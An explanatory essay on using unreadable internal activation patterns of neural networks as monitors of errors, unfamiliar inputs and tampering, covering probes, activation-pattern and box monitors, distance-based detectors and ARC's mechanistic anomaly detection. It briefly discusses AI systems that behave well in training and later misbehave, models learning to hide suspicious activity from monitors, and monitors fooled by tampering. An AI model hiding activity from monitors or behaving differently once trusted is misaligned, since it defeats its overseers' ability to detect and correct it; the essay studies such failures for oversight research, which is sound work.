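# Can internal codes that people cannot read make neural networks' decisions more reliable?

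## What is an internal code, and what would make a decision more reliable?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure gradually changes the weights until the program gives good answers on a collection of examples. Neural networks label photographs, find pedestrians in self-driving cars' camera images and write text. Their designers choose the training procedure and the examples, but nobody writes the rules the trained network follows, and people usually can't tell afterwards what they are.

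A neural network computes many intermediate numbers between its input and its answer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers mean. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) defines an interpretability method as any process that characterises an AI system's computations in terms humans can understand. A less ambitious idea is to use the numbers without knowing what they mean, either as warning signs of mistakes or as a way of fixing them.

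### From an input to a decision

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and usually applies a simple rule to the total. One common rule, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive total unchanged. The result is the unit's activation. The activations of one layer, written in a row, form a vector.

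Suppose a tiny network decides whether a lamp is on the left or the right of a picture. Its two inputs are the brightness of the left half and of the right half, each normally between 0 and 5, and it has one layer of three units. Unit A computes left minus right, unit B computes right minus left, and unit C computes the average of the two inputs. All three apply ReLU. A final step gives "left" a score of twice A plus C and "right" a score of twice B plus C, and the side with the higher score is the decision.

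| Input (left, right) | Activation vector (A, B, C) | On–off pattern | Scores (left, right) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 1, 0, 1.5 | on, off, on | 3.5, 1.5 | left |
| 4, 1 | 3, 0, 2.5 | on, off, on | 8.5, 2.5 | left |
| 1, 3 | 0, 2, 2 | off, on, on | 2, 6 | right |

For the input (2, 1), unit B's total is −1, so ReLU sets its activation to zero. The on–off pattern records only which units ended above zero. It is much coarser than the vector, so the inputs (2, 1) and (4, 1) have different vectors but the same pattern. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of ways to catch errors in machine perception, that on–off patterns take far less memory to store than full activation values. But the pattern can miss a fault that the vector reveals. If the camera breaks and reports a left brightness of 50, the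 vector becomes (49, 0, 25.5), which is unlike anything in the table, but the pattern is still on, off, on.

Real networks have many layers, and each layer's activation vector is the input to the next. In image classifiers, units in early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and units in later layers to more complicated patterns.

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carry a separate vector for each token through all the layers. Each layer adds its result to the vector, and a final step turns the last layer's vector into a score for every possible next token. A 100-token answer from a model with 40 layers therefore produces 4,000 vectors, each of which may have thousands of entries. Anyone who wants to use them has to choose a layer and either a token or a way of averaging over tokens.

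The running total also has no ReLU of its own, so it has no natural on–off pattern. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of interpretability methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that nothing in that part of the network singles out the individual entries as meaningful. Researchers usually look for directions there instead. A direction is a fixed set of weights used to add up all the entries of a vector.

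An internal code is a recurring pattern of activations, or a summary of one, that carries information about the input or the decision. It can be a single unit, an on–off pattern, a direction, or a cluster of nearby vectors. In the lamp network, the pattern "on, off, on" is an internal code because it recurs and carries the information that the left half is brighter.

### Two ways for a code to be unreadable

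Anyone can read the lamp network because its units do things that have names. Units in large networks often do things that have no name. Many respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated to each other, which interpretability researchers call polysemanticity. "Not human-readable" can therefore describe two different situations.

One kind of unreadable code is an unlabelled code, meaning that nobody knows what it stands for. Barez and colleagues' definition of a concept allows for such codes, because it covers any distinct, reusable unit of information, whether or not it has a natural human description. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) go further and assume that machines have concepts that people lack. Their example is the Go program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 surprised top players.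 They suggest that the move may have come from a general pattern in the board position that humans had not thought of. A code stops being unlabelled if people work out what it stands for. Some unlabelled codes may have no good name in any language, but others may simply not have been examined.

In the other situation, people choose what they want to detect, and only the pattern that detects it is opaque. Most probes are like this. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. Räuker and colleagues describe the procedure in three steps:

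1. Collect examples that vary in the property of interest, such as questions that the network answers rightly and questions that it answers wrongly.
2. Run them through the network and record the activations.
3. Train a model on those activations to predict the property.

The simplest version is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced as a tool for studying a network's intermediate layers. It multiplies each activation by a weight of its own and adds up the results, usually with a constant:

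score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are activations, the w's are the probe's weights and b is the constant. Geometrically, the probe draws a flat boundary through the space of activation vectors. *Probing the Probes* (2025) explains that vectors with the property should fall on one side and those without it on the other, and that standard statistical methods such as logistic regression find the weights.

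For the lamp network, a probe for "this answer is likely to be wrong" might use the weights −1, −1 and 1, with no constant. The input (4, 1) then scores −3 − 0 + 2.5 = −0.5. The input (3, 3), whose activation vector is (0, 0, 3), scores 3, which makes sense because two equally bright halves give the network no basis for an answer.

With language models, the probe must also combine many vectors, one per token, into one score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on probes for Google's language model, describes the simplest method, which is to score every token and take the mean. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares types of probes, including attention probes, which also learn how much each token should count.

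A person can still make sense of the weights −1, −1 and 1. But a probe on a large language model may have thousands of weights, and a person learns almost nothing from reading them, even if they know what the probe is for.

The two cases call for different evidence. Researchers can test a probe on labeled examples that they did not use for training and count its mistakes. But the probe may still track something that happens to accompany the chosen property rather than the property itself. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe for parts of speech that actually picks up how common a word is. A code that predicts the target only through such an accidental cue is a spurious code.

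Nobody has specified what an unlabelled code should detect, so researchers have no correct answers to check it against. They can only test whether it is useful for something, such as making errors easier to predict. It too can be spurious, and this is harder to notice without a stated meaning to compare it with.

A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that unlabelled codes are useful, because people supplied the probe's meaning when they labelled its training examples. Some methods fall between probes and unlabelled codes. For example, *Searching for Internal Symbols Underlying Deep Learning* (Lee and Vijayan, 2024) finds clusters of activations without using labels, then counts which labels occur with each cluster.

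A familiar name does not make a code fully readable. Hewitt and colleagues discuss a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activation correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. They would rather use a new word for it, because calling it "sentiment" encourages people to assume that it matches the human concept, when it probably differs systematically.

### Four uses for a code

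Engineers call a system reliable when there is evidence that it can be depended on to do a specified job for a specified time under specified conditions (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*). A claim of reliability therefore needs to define failure and describe where the system will operate, and an accuracy figure alone does neither. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and treats all four as separate from capability. For example, two classifiers may each get one photograph in ten wrong. If one fails only on blurred photographs and the other fails at random, the first is much easier to use safely.

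An internal code could help in four ways.

**Predicting that an answer is wrong** doesn't change the answer, but it can improve reliability by letting the system decline to answer or pass the case to a person. Pan and colleagues count such a response as reliable when the system has detected that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. The drawback is that some questions no longer get an automatic answer, including some that the network had right.

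**Flagging an unfamiliar or tampered input.** An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that was not in the training data. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish several varieties. The input may show something outside the network's categories, such as a dog crossing the road when the network has no category for dogs. It may also show a familiar thing through fog or a faulty sensor, or in an unusual state, such as an overturned truck. An adversarial input, by contrast, is an ordinary input that someone has deliberately altered to make the network fail with high confidence.

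Ferreira and colleagues stress that a network's decision can be right even when its input is unfamiliar. The lamp network's broken camera produced a very strange activation vector, but "left" was still the right answer if the lamp really stood on the left. The network can also easily err on an ordinary input, such as one with two almost equal halves. Ferreira and colleagues would therefore judge monitors by how well they detect incorrect predictions. Results on unfamiliar inputs need to be read separately from results on errors, even when the same code produces both.

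One way to correct a network's answer is to read a better one off the code and use that instead. Another is to change the code while the network is running and let the remaining layers compute a new answer. This second method works only if the network uses the code to make its decision, which isn't necessary for predicting errors. Both Räuker and colleagues and Barez and colleagues warn that a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the network may never use it. Unused information can still predict errors, but changing it would not change the decision. Testing whether the network uses the code requires a causal intervention, which means changing the code and observing whether the decision changes. Corrections also have to be counted net, so a method that fixes six wrong answers and spoils four right ones has gained two.

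Developers could use a code to **shape training so that fewer errors arise**, either by choosing which examples a network needs more of or by penalising an unwanted pattern. If this works, the network itself improves and may need less monitoring afterwards. But training that rewards the network for not triggering a warning signal can remove the signal and leave the errors in place. Barez and colleagues list a related open problem in monitoring, which is that models may learn to hide suspicious activity when they are monitored.

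The first two uses need a monitor, which is any procedure that checks a running network and flags decisions that look untrustworthy. A monitor can examine just the raw input, or the confidence the network assigns to its output, and these simpler monitors are the natural alternatives to any monitor that relies on internal codes. Not every probe is a monitor. A probe for parts of speech, for example, is a research tool, and it becomes part of a monitor only when someone uses its score to flag decisions.

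### Transfer, and how to score a monitor

Researchers normally fit a probe or code on one set of inputs and test it on new examples of the same kind. Transfer is a harder test that measures how well the probe or code works, unchanged, on a different kind of input. For example, someone might train an error probe on arithmetic questions and then apply it to history questions. The history questions can be out-of-distribution for the probe even if the language model was trained on many similar ones.

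Researchers most often compare monitors by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of errors that a monitor catches against the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

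Take five answers and a monitor whose score should be high when the answer is wrong.

| Answer | Monitor's score | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.6 | right |
| 3 | 0.4 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.3 | right |
| 5 | 0.1 | right |

Two wrong answers and three right ones make six wrong–right pairs. Answer 1 outscores all three right answers. Answer 3 outscores answers 4 and 5 but not answer 2. The monitor orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. (A tie would count as half.) Rabanser and colleagues apply the same measure to confidence, counting the share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence.

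AUROC measures only ranking. It doesn't account for how rare errors are, which has a large effect on how many of a monitor's alarms are false. It also doesn't show where to set the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor in the table flags answers 1 and 2, so it catches one of the two errors and raises one false alarm. At 0.35, it catches both errors and still raises only one false alarm. If every score were half as large on a new kind of question, the order would be the same and the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the highest score would be 0.45, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would never flag an answer.

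## Why might a code be useful if nobody can read it?

The case for using unlabelled codes as warning signs rests on a short argument:

1. The activations that produce a decision carry information about how the network reached it.
2. A network can reach the same decision in a good way or a bad way, and these can leave different traces in the activations.
3. A computer can compare traces without having a name for anything in them.
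4. So nobody has to name the codes in order to detect bad decisions.

The activations are the steps of the computation, and a computer could compare traces of them even if nobody had named them. For example, a program that stored only the usual range of each activation in the lamp network would flag the broken camera, even if its programmer didn't know what any of the units compute.

The main doubts are whether good and bad decisions leave different traces, and whether a computer can pick out the differences that matter. The argument shows at most that names are unnecessary where the traces differ.

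Filan (2023) asks whether people could detect bad behaviour in an AI system without knowing exactly what that behaviour looks like. The question introduces an interview with the researcher Mark Xu, who was working on it with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI safety. ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that a network produced for different reasons than its normal outputs.

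### The diamond and the camera

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) illustrates the idea with a diamond in a vault. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting at information that a network has but does not output.) Cameras watch the diamond, and a neural network predicts what they will record over the next hour. Suppose the owner uses these predictions to compare plans for protecting the diamond, and prefers plans after which it still appears on camera. The diamond might appear because it is still there, or because someone has stolen it and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted image is the same in both cases, and the plans may be too complicated for the owner to spot the trick.

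The network's activations may still differ. If the screen is slightly crooked and the network correctly predicts a strip of wall at its edge, some part of the network probably carries information about the screen.

A very simple network could first predict what will happen in the vault and then derive the image from that prediction. In this network, unit 1 is on if the diamond stays, unit 2 is on if a thief takes it and puts up a screen, and unit 3 is on if a thief takes it and leaves the stand visibly empty. The image shows a diamond if unit 1 or unit 2 is on.

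Researchers study this network only on trusted cases, where they are sure nobody touched the camera. Unit 2 never comes on in these cases, so they never find out what it does. But they find that in every trusted case, the image shows a diamond exactly when unit 1 is on.

| Case | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Diamond in image? | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, diamond stays | on | off | off | yes | yes |
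| Trusted, visible theft | off | off | on | no | yes |
| New, theft behind a screen | off | on | off | yes | **no** |

In the new case, the image shows a diamond although unit 1 is off. The researchers' explanation is incomplete, and its failure reveals the tampering.

If we delete all the labels, the rule still fails in the new case, and a computer can still check it, even if nobody knows that unit 1 has anything to do with diamonds. The check needs only a description of which parts of the network normally account for the output. Mechanistic anomaly detection therefore still uses an explanation but, unlike interpretability, doesn't require a person to understand it.

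Although the codes have no labels, people still have to label each trusted case "no tampering here", and the method is only as reliable as those judgements.

This also differs from looking for out-of-distribution inputs because, as ARC points out, a network may process an ordinary input in an abnormal way, or a very strange input in the normal way. ARC also hoped to catch an AI system that behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal, and then misbehaves once people rely on it. Such a system might receive ordinary inputs when it starts to misbehave.

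### What counts as the normal reason

ARC's formal version starts with a function f that turns an input x into a number. The function combines the network with some property of its output, such as whether the predicted image shows a diamond. On a trusted set of inputs, D, the value of f varies around its mean, E[f]. Given a new input x*, the task is to work out how much of the deviation

f(x*) − E[f]

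comes from the reasons that normally make f vary on D.

Suppose the diamond appears in 80% of trusted cases, so E[f] = 0.8. In the screen case, f(x*) = 1, which is 0.2 above average. But unit 1 is off, so by the usual rule f should be 0, which is 0.8 below average. The normal reasons therefore explain none of the rise, and something else must have raised f by 1.

A real network may have many partial reasons for one behaviour, and a few cases of tampering may slip into the trusted set. ARC therefore suggests choosing a small ε, larger than the share of trusted cases that tampering could explain. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on D might then be the full set of good reasons. If even one such set fails to account for the new case, the monitor flags the case.

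For example, suppose three unnamed reasons produce 60%, 39.5% and 0.5% of the diamond's appearances, and ε is 1%. The two common reasons together cover 99.5%, so they might be the only good ones, and a new case that depends on the rare reason raises an alarm. If either common reason is removed, the remaining two cover far too little, so cases that depend on a common reason pass.

The rare reason may be harmless. ARC gives the extreme example of a billion equally important, harmless reasons, with ε set at one in a billion. Each is then rare enough to look like tampering.

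### Explanations too large to read

In the toy network, one line of text explains the normal behaviour. Large networks are unlikely to have such short explanations, because training can build structure anywhere in the weights, and an explanation has to cover all the structure that matters. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the example of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. Explaining why "happy" and "smile" go together in its output might take as many as 175 billion numbers.

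No person could read such an explanation, but a computer might still find it, because training has searched a space of the same size to produce the network. ARC considers an explanation that people can read much harder to find than any explanation at all.

Even this limit on size may not hold. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and the rules fit into about 200 bits. Yet explaining a regularity in the grid may require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC suggests that a search could still find this pattern with little computation, because the pattern matters only if it appears often.

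ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) accepts that the explanation may be as incomprehensible as the network, and that an algorithm, rather than a person, will use it. This requires a way to tell good explanations from bad ones without reading them. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a score for this. The score is the sum, in bits, of how many arbitrary-looking choices the explanation contains and how surprising the network's behaviour remains given the explanation. Lower scores are better.

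ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight on–off inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Surprise left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which usually outputs TRUE | 1 | about 106 | about 107 |
| The bottom half computes the opposite of the top half, and an OR joins them | 23 | 0 | 23 |

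The last explanation is the best because "something or its opposite" is always true. It is also a proof, but ARC does not require proofs for large networks, because a proof would have to rule out every possible interaction between the parts. With ARC's "heuristic explanations", one instead assumes that parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection. This makes the explanations easier to produce but open to revision.

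### ARC's programme in 2026

ARC has not turned any of this into a working detector. Since 2025 it has concentrated on the narrower problem of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would with the same computing power. *Competing with sampling* illustrates why this could matter for safety. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Waiting for a catastrophe to occur would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸.

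In a 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC reports that one of its algorithms beats random sampling on multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, when averaged over different settings of the weights. The overview lists mechanistic anomaly detection as optional and mostly set aside for now. Nobody has stated the hope as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the researcher admits having no idea how it would work.

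The test cases are also tiny. The networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* have fewer than 1,500 parameters and still lack an interpretation, while GPT-3 has over 100 million times as many parameters.

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, is excited about the programme, but in *Returning to ARC* he gives it only about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's work obsolete. He thinks that good explanations very likely exist for everything a network does, but that the chance of finding them with reasonable effort is less than 50%. If the programme is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of learning this within 6 to 12 months.

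The vault story is therefore an argument and a research goal. The monitors researchers have built, including those in 2025 experiments, use much simpler statistics on activations, and their results do not depend on ARC's theory or confirm it.

### When different reasons leave the same trace

ARC has looked for cases in which two clearly different reasons produce the same result and no efficient test can tell them apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes a case from number theory that almost qualifies. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by raising a smaller number a to the nth power and dividing the result by n. If the remainder is a, n passes.

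Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, whatever a is. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting one from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. The factors never appear in the calculation, so the intermediate results don't plainly show why the number passed. In the vault analogy, a prime is a real diamond and a Carmichael number is a convincing screen.

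Mathematicians have efficient tests that separate the two, so this is not a true counterexample. But they had the Fermat test for centuries before they found better tests, and ARC knows of no automatic way to get from the Fermat test to the better ones. Christiano guessed a 20% chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

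That estimate is low, but the claim is very demanding, because ARC wants a method that works in the worst case. A monitor can be useful without meeting that standard. Labelled codes would also have the same problem, because if no efficient test for tampering exists, understanding the network wouldn't provide one.

### When the monitor learns the wrong difference

A more specific objection is that the monitor might track what a person would believe instead of what is true. Suppose the toy network also has a unit 4, which is on whenever someone watching the footage would believe that the diamond is safe. In the trusted cases this belief is always correct, so units 1 and 4 agree. The rule "the image shows a diamond exactly when unit 4 is on" therefore fits those cases just as well as the rule about unit 1. But a good screen fools the viewer, so unit 4 is on in the tampering case too. The rule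 still holds, and no alarm sounds.

AI safety researchers call a component like this a human simulator. It is a serious problem for the argument because a label would help in this case. Anyone who knew that unit 4 represented "what a viewer would believe" would refuse to build a monitor on it.

Defenders of mechanistic anomaly detection concede that where people cannot check the answers, it needs something more, which may be interpretability. They reply that the problem is smaller where people can check the answers with enough effort, because people could then collect trusted cases varied enough to make flagging everything else practical. In the screen case, units 1 and 4 differ for the first time, so a monitor that flags any new pattern would flag it without having to determine which unit is right. Such a monitor would be most useful against rare but disastrous failures, where a few extra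 alarms do little harm by comparison.

A monitor that flags every new pattern will also flag harmless ones, a problem ARC itself raises. The diamond may appear on camera because nobody tried to steal it, because a clever defence stopped the thief, or because someone tampered with the sensors. If the trusted cases included no robberies, a new defence is as unfamiliar as tampering, and the monitor may flag both. Nobody knows how common such false alarms would be. It might take something outlandish to trigger one, or just an unfamiliar model of drill.

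One answer is to tolerate many false alarms, as long as the monitor catches the bad cases and it is practical to examine or discard everything it flags. ARC also suggests adding another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether nobody attempts a theft or a clever defence defeats one, the camera image and the plate reading agree because the diamond is in place, whereas under tampering they agree because the thief made them agree. A monitor that looked for the usual common cause could pass the clever defence and still flag the tampering. ARC has mostly set this idea aside until it knows what its explanations will look like, so it remains a sketch.

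Both objections arise because the trusted cases fit many descriptions of the normal reason. A broad enough description counts even betrayal as normal, because an AI system that always pursues its own goal may behave well in training for the same reason that it later cheats. Almost everything counts as new if the description is narrow enough. A computer can detect that a trace is different without any names, but deciding which differences matter takes further information, and names are one possible source of it.

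### Trust without insight

Even when a monitor works, its users rely on something they can't inspect. Philosophers disagree about whether this can be reasonable. Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that it can, a view they call computational reliabilism. They were writing about computer simulations, and argued that people should trust the results when the simulation is a reliable process. Evidence of reliability can come from verification and validation, robustness checks, the history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

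Durán and Karin Jongsma made the same case for medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). Some critics were not persuaded. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say that one of the most prominent worries was about the merits of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning, arguing that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time. Supporters of transparency hold instead that a person is justified once someone has shown how the algorithm arrived at the output. People trust microscopes on grounds similar to Durán's, because the makers use the laws of optics, the users know what to look for, and other scientists can challenge what the users report.

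This standard is stricter than a good test score. Durán discusses a 2016 study in which Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It reached an AUROC of 0.954. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently found some real regularity in the photographs. Durán still denies that facial traits can justify calling anyone a criminal, however accurate the network is. He also doubts that it would do as well on a larger and more varied collection.

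For Durán, reliability is a propensity to get things right across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. A track record is only evidence of this propensity. That seems the right standard for an unlabelled code as well. The code can be reliable even if nobody understands it, but success on one collection of inputs isn't enough to show that it is.

ARC agrees with Durán that no person needs to understand the network, but it is far more suspicious of track records, because a network that misbehaves only in rare circumstances can have a spotless one. ARC wants the justification for trusting the network to come from an algorithm's inspection of its internals. People would then have to decide whether to trust that algorithm, and Durán's kinds of evidence would be relevant to that decision.

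### Do activation patterns represent anything?

*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) argues that saying a unit "represents" something, as we might say unit 1 represents the diamond, confuses two meanings of the word. In the functional sense, a pattern of activations is a representation if it has identifiable effects on what the network does, and many patterns do. In the relational sense, it has to stand for some particular aspect of the world. Duede accepts that a network's inputs and outputs do this, but finds no good reason to believe that its inner units and layers generally do. He prefers the neutral term "learned transformations".

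One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts a property of chemical compounds. Its makers looked at the activations and concluded that early layers had learned about single elements and later layers about interactions between elements. Duede objects that they assumed what they needed to show, since information can pass through a layer without any part of it standing for a chemical concept. He also notes that retraining a network, or slightly changing its data, can change what every unit contributes.

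Duede is equally sceptical of the claim that the contents exist but are too complex for people to grasp. He asks what reason there is to think they exist if nobody could interpret them even in principle. This challenges Hewitt and colleagues' idea of machine concepts.

The argument for unlabelled codes can hold without such concepts. A monitor needs the activations to differ between good and bad decisions, and they can differ whether or not they represent anything. Duede's objection is stronger when someone interprets the monitor's alarm. A computer can check whether a computation is unlike the trusted ones by comparing activations, but concluding that the diamond is gone requires evidence that the code tracks the diamond itself and not the picture on the screen.

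## Can a monitor tell a familiar computation from an unfamiliar one?

A monitor can store the codes a network produces in normal operation and flag any that differ, without interpreting them. This requires a collection of trusted inputs but no examples of errors, which is useful when nobody has yet seen the worst errors. However, an unusual activation vector doesn't always come with a wrong answer, as the lamp network's broken camera showed.

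### Storing which units were on

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor of this kind from on–off patterns. One of their test networks reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. They watched a layer of 40 ReLU units close to the output. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the network as usual, then run all the training images through it again.
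2. Each time the network classifies an image correctly, store the layer's on–off pattern in a list for that digit.
3. Add to each list every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ units. (The number of units in which two patterns differ is their Hamming distance.)
4. When the network calls a new image a 7, look for its pattern in the list for 7, and raise a flag if it isn't there.

In the lamp network, the list for "left" starts with the single pattern "on, off, on". At γ = 0, the monitor accepts only that pattern. At γ = 1, it also accepts the three patterns that differ from it in one unit, including "off, off, on". Two equally bright halves produce "off, off, on", so the monitor flags this ambiguous input at γ = 0 but accepts it at γ = 1.

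Some widening is necessary because 40 units have about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible patterns and MNIST has only 60,000 training images. Many ordinary new images will produce a pattern that no training image did. Each stored pattern has 40 neighbours at distance 1 and 780 at distance 2, so at γ = 2 it covers 821 patterns, including itself.

Cheng and his co-authors chose γ by raising it step by step on labelled images until a flagged decision was reasonably likely to be wrong. The monitor therefore learns its patterns without seeing errors, but its designers need some errors to decide how strict to make it.

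The network misread 1.19% of the test images, or 119 in 10,000. Converted to the same scale, the monitor's results were:

| γ | Images flagged | Errors caught | False alarms | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 | 37 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 | 75 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 | 100 |

Flagging 766 images at random would catch only about 9 errors, so the patterns do carry information about mistakes. But no setting catches most of the errors while keeping false alarms low. At γ = 0 the monitor catches 69% of the errors, with about eight false alarms for each error caught. At γ = 2 nearly a third of the images it flags are errors, but it misses 84% of all errors.

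The best setting depends on how much trouble a flag causes. If a person can check every flagged image, γ = 0 is attractive, because the error rate among the remaining images falls from 1.19% to 0.4%. At γ = 2 it falls only to 1.0%, which hardly justifies checking the flagged images.

A second test used German traffic signs, with a monitor for the stop sign only. At γ = 3 it flagged 4.58% of the images, and the network was wrong on 54.54% of those. The percentages match a sample of 240 images, in which case the monitor flagged only 11 images and the network got 6 of them wrong.

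Neither test compared the monitor with the network's own confidence, so it is unclear whether looking inside the network was necessary. A known weakness of confidence is that it can be high for unfamiliar inputs. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, gave an MNIST digit classifier 10,000 pictures of clothing, and it classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a probability of at least 0.95.

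### Storing ranges instead

On–off patterns miss faults like the lamp network's broken camera. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, stored the lowest and highest value of each unit instead. These ranges form a rectangle for two units, and a box with one dimension per unit for more. If the lamp monitor's box for "left" is built from only the inputs (2, 1) and (4, 1), it runs from 1 to 3 for unit A and from 1.5 to 2.5 for unit C, and unit B has to be 0. The broken camera's vector, (49, 0, 25.5), is far outside this box.

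One box per class can contain a lot of empty space. People write a 7 with or without a bar, for example, and a box big enough for both styles might also contain vectors that resemble neither. Henzinger and his co-authors grouped each class's vectors into clusters and drew a box around each cluster. The monitor accepts a decision if the vector falls in any box for the predicted class. It can also check several layers and accept the decision only if every layer passes.

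Boxes are cheap, since each needs only two numbers per unit. On MNIST the box monitor took 2 seconds to check 10,000 images while watching four layers. The on–off monitor took 17 seconds with one layer, and when the researchers tried it on a layer of 84 units, their computer ran out of memory. (Later researchers got around this by storing the patterns as plain arrays on graphics processors.)

The box experiments mostly addressed a different question from the MNIST one above. The researchers trained each network on some of the classes in a dataset and then showed it all of them. A network that wasn't trained on the digit 9 gets every 9 wrong, so in this test every unfamiliar image is also an error. The good results are evidence that boxes detect new classes, but much weaker evidence that they detect mistakes on familiar ones, which the researchers treat as a separate task.

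A vector outside every box certainly differs from everything the monitor has stored, but one inside a box may still belong to something new.

Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, tried such monitors on a laboratory race track, where a network picked a vehicle's route from camera images. Small changes in the light set off false alarms. To prevent this, he calculated, for each training image, the range of values each monitored unit could take if the pixels, or the values in some earlier layer, changed by up to a chosen amount Δ. The monitor stores these ranges, so an input within Δ of a training image is mathematically guaranteed never to raise an alarm.

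On the track, false alarms fell from 0.62% of images to 0.125%, and the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice about as often as before. However, the monitor is guaranteed to raise no alarm when a training image's pixels are changed by less than Δ, even if the change is adversarial and makes the network give a wrong answer.

### Measuring distance

Boxes treat each unit separately, so they miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose two units each average 5 on trusted inputs, with a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.9). A box from 2 to 8 on each unit contains (7, 7), which fits this pattern, but it also contains (7, 3), which departs sharply from it because one unit is high while the other is low.

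The Mahalanobis distance takes such relationships into account:

d(a) = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

Here a is the new activation vector and μ is the average trusted vector. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. With a single unit, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. In the example, (7, 7) has a distance of about 2.1 and (7, 3) has a distance of about 8.9, although both are the same straight-line distance from the average. For a classifier, researchers usually compute an average for each class and use the distance to the nearest one.

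This works best if the trusted vectors form a single oval cloud around each average. Nearest-neighbour detectors don't need this shape, because they keep all the trusted vectors and measure a new vector's distance to the closest few. But a distance of 1 may be unusually large where the trusted vectors are crowded and ordinary where they are sparse.

The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing how crowded the space is around the new vector and around its neighbours. A score near 1 is normal, and a much higher score marks an outlier. If the new vector is a distance of 1 from its neighbours and they are 0.1 from theirs, its score is roughly 10.

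Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) combine several of these ideas in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. They group training inputs by which units are on, as in the 2018 monitor, and then draw boxes around the groups. They replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score, such as the number of ranges a new input falls outside. They also cover several layers, and in one version they average the scores over all classes, weighted by the probability the network gives each class.

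They tested this on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small photographs, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of larger ones. "Far" inputs look very different from the training images, such as handwritten digits or textures. "Near" inputs are photographs of things that resemble the known categories but don't belong to them. These are the AUROCs for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones:

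| Detector | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet, far | ImageNet, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Boxes, predicted class only | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
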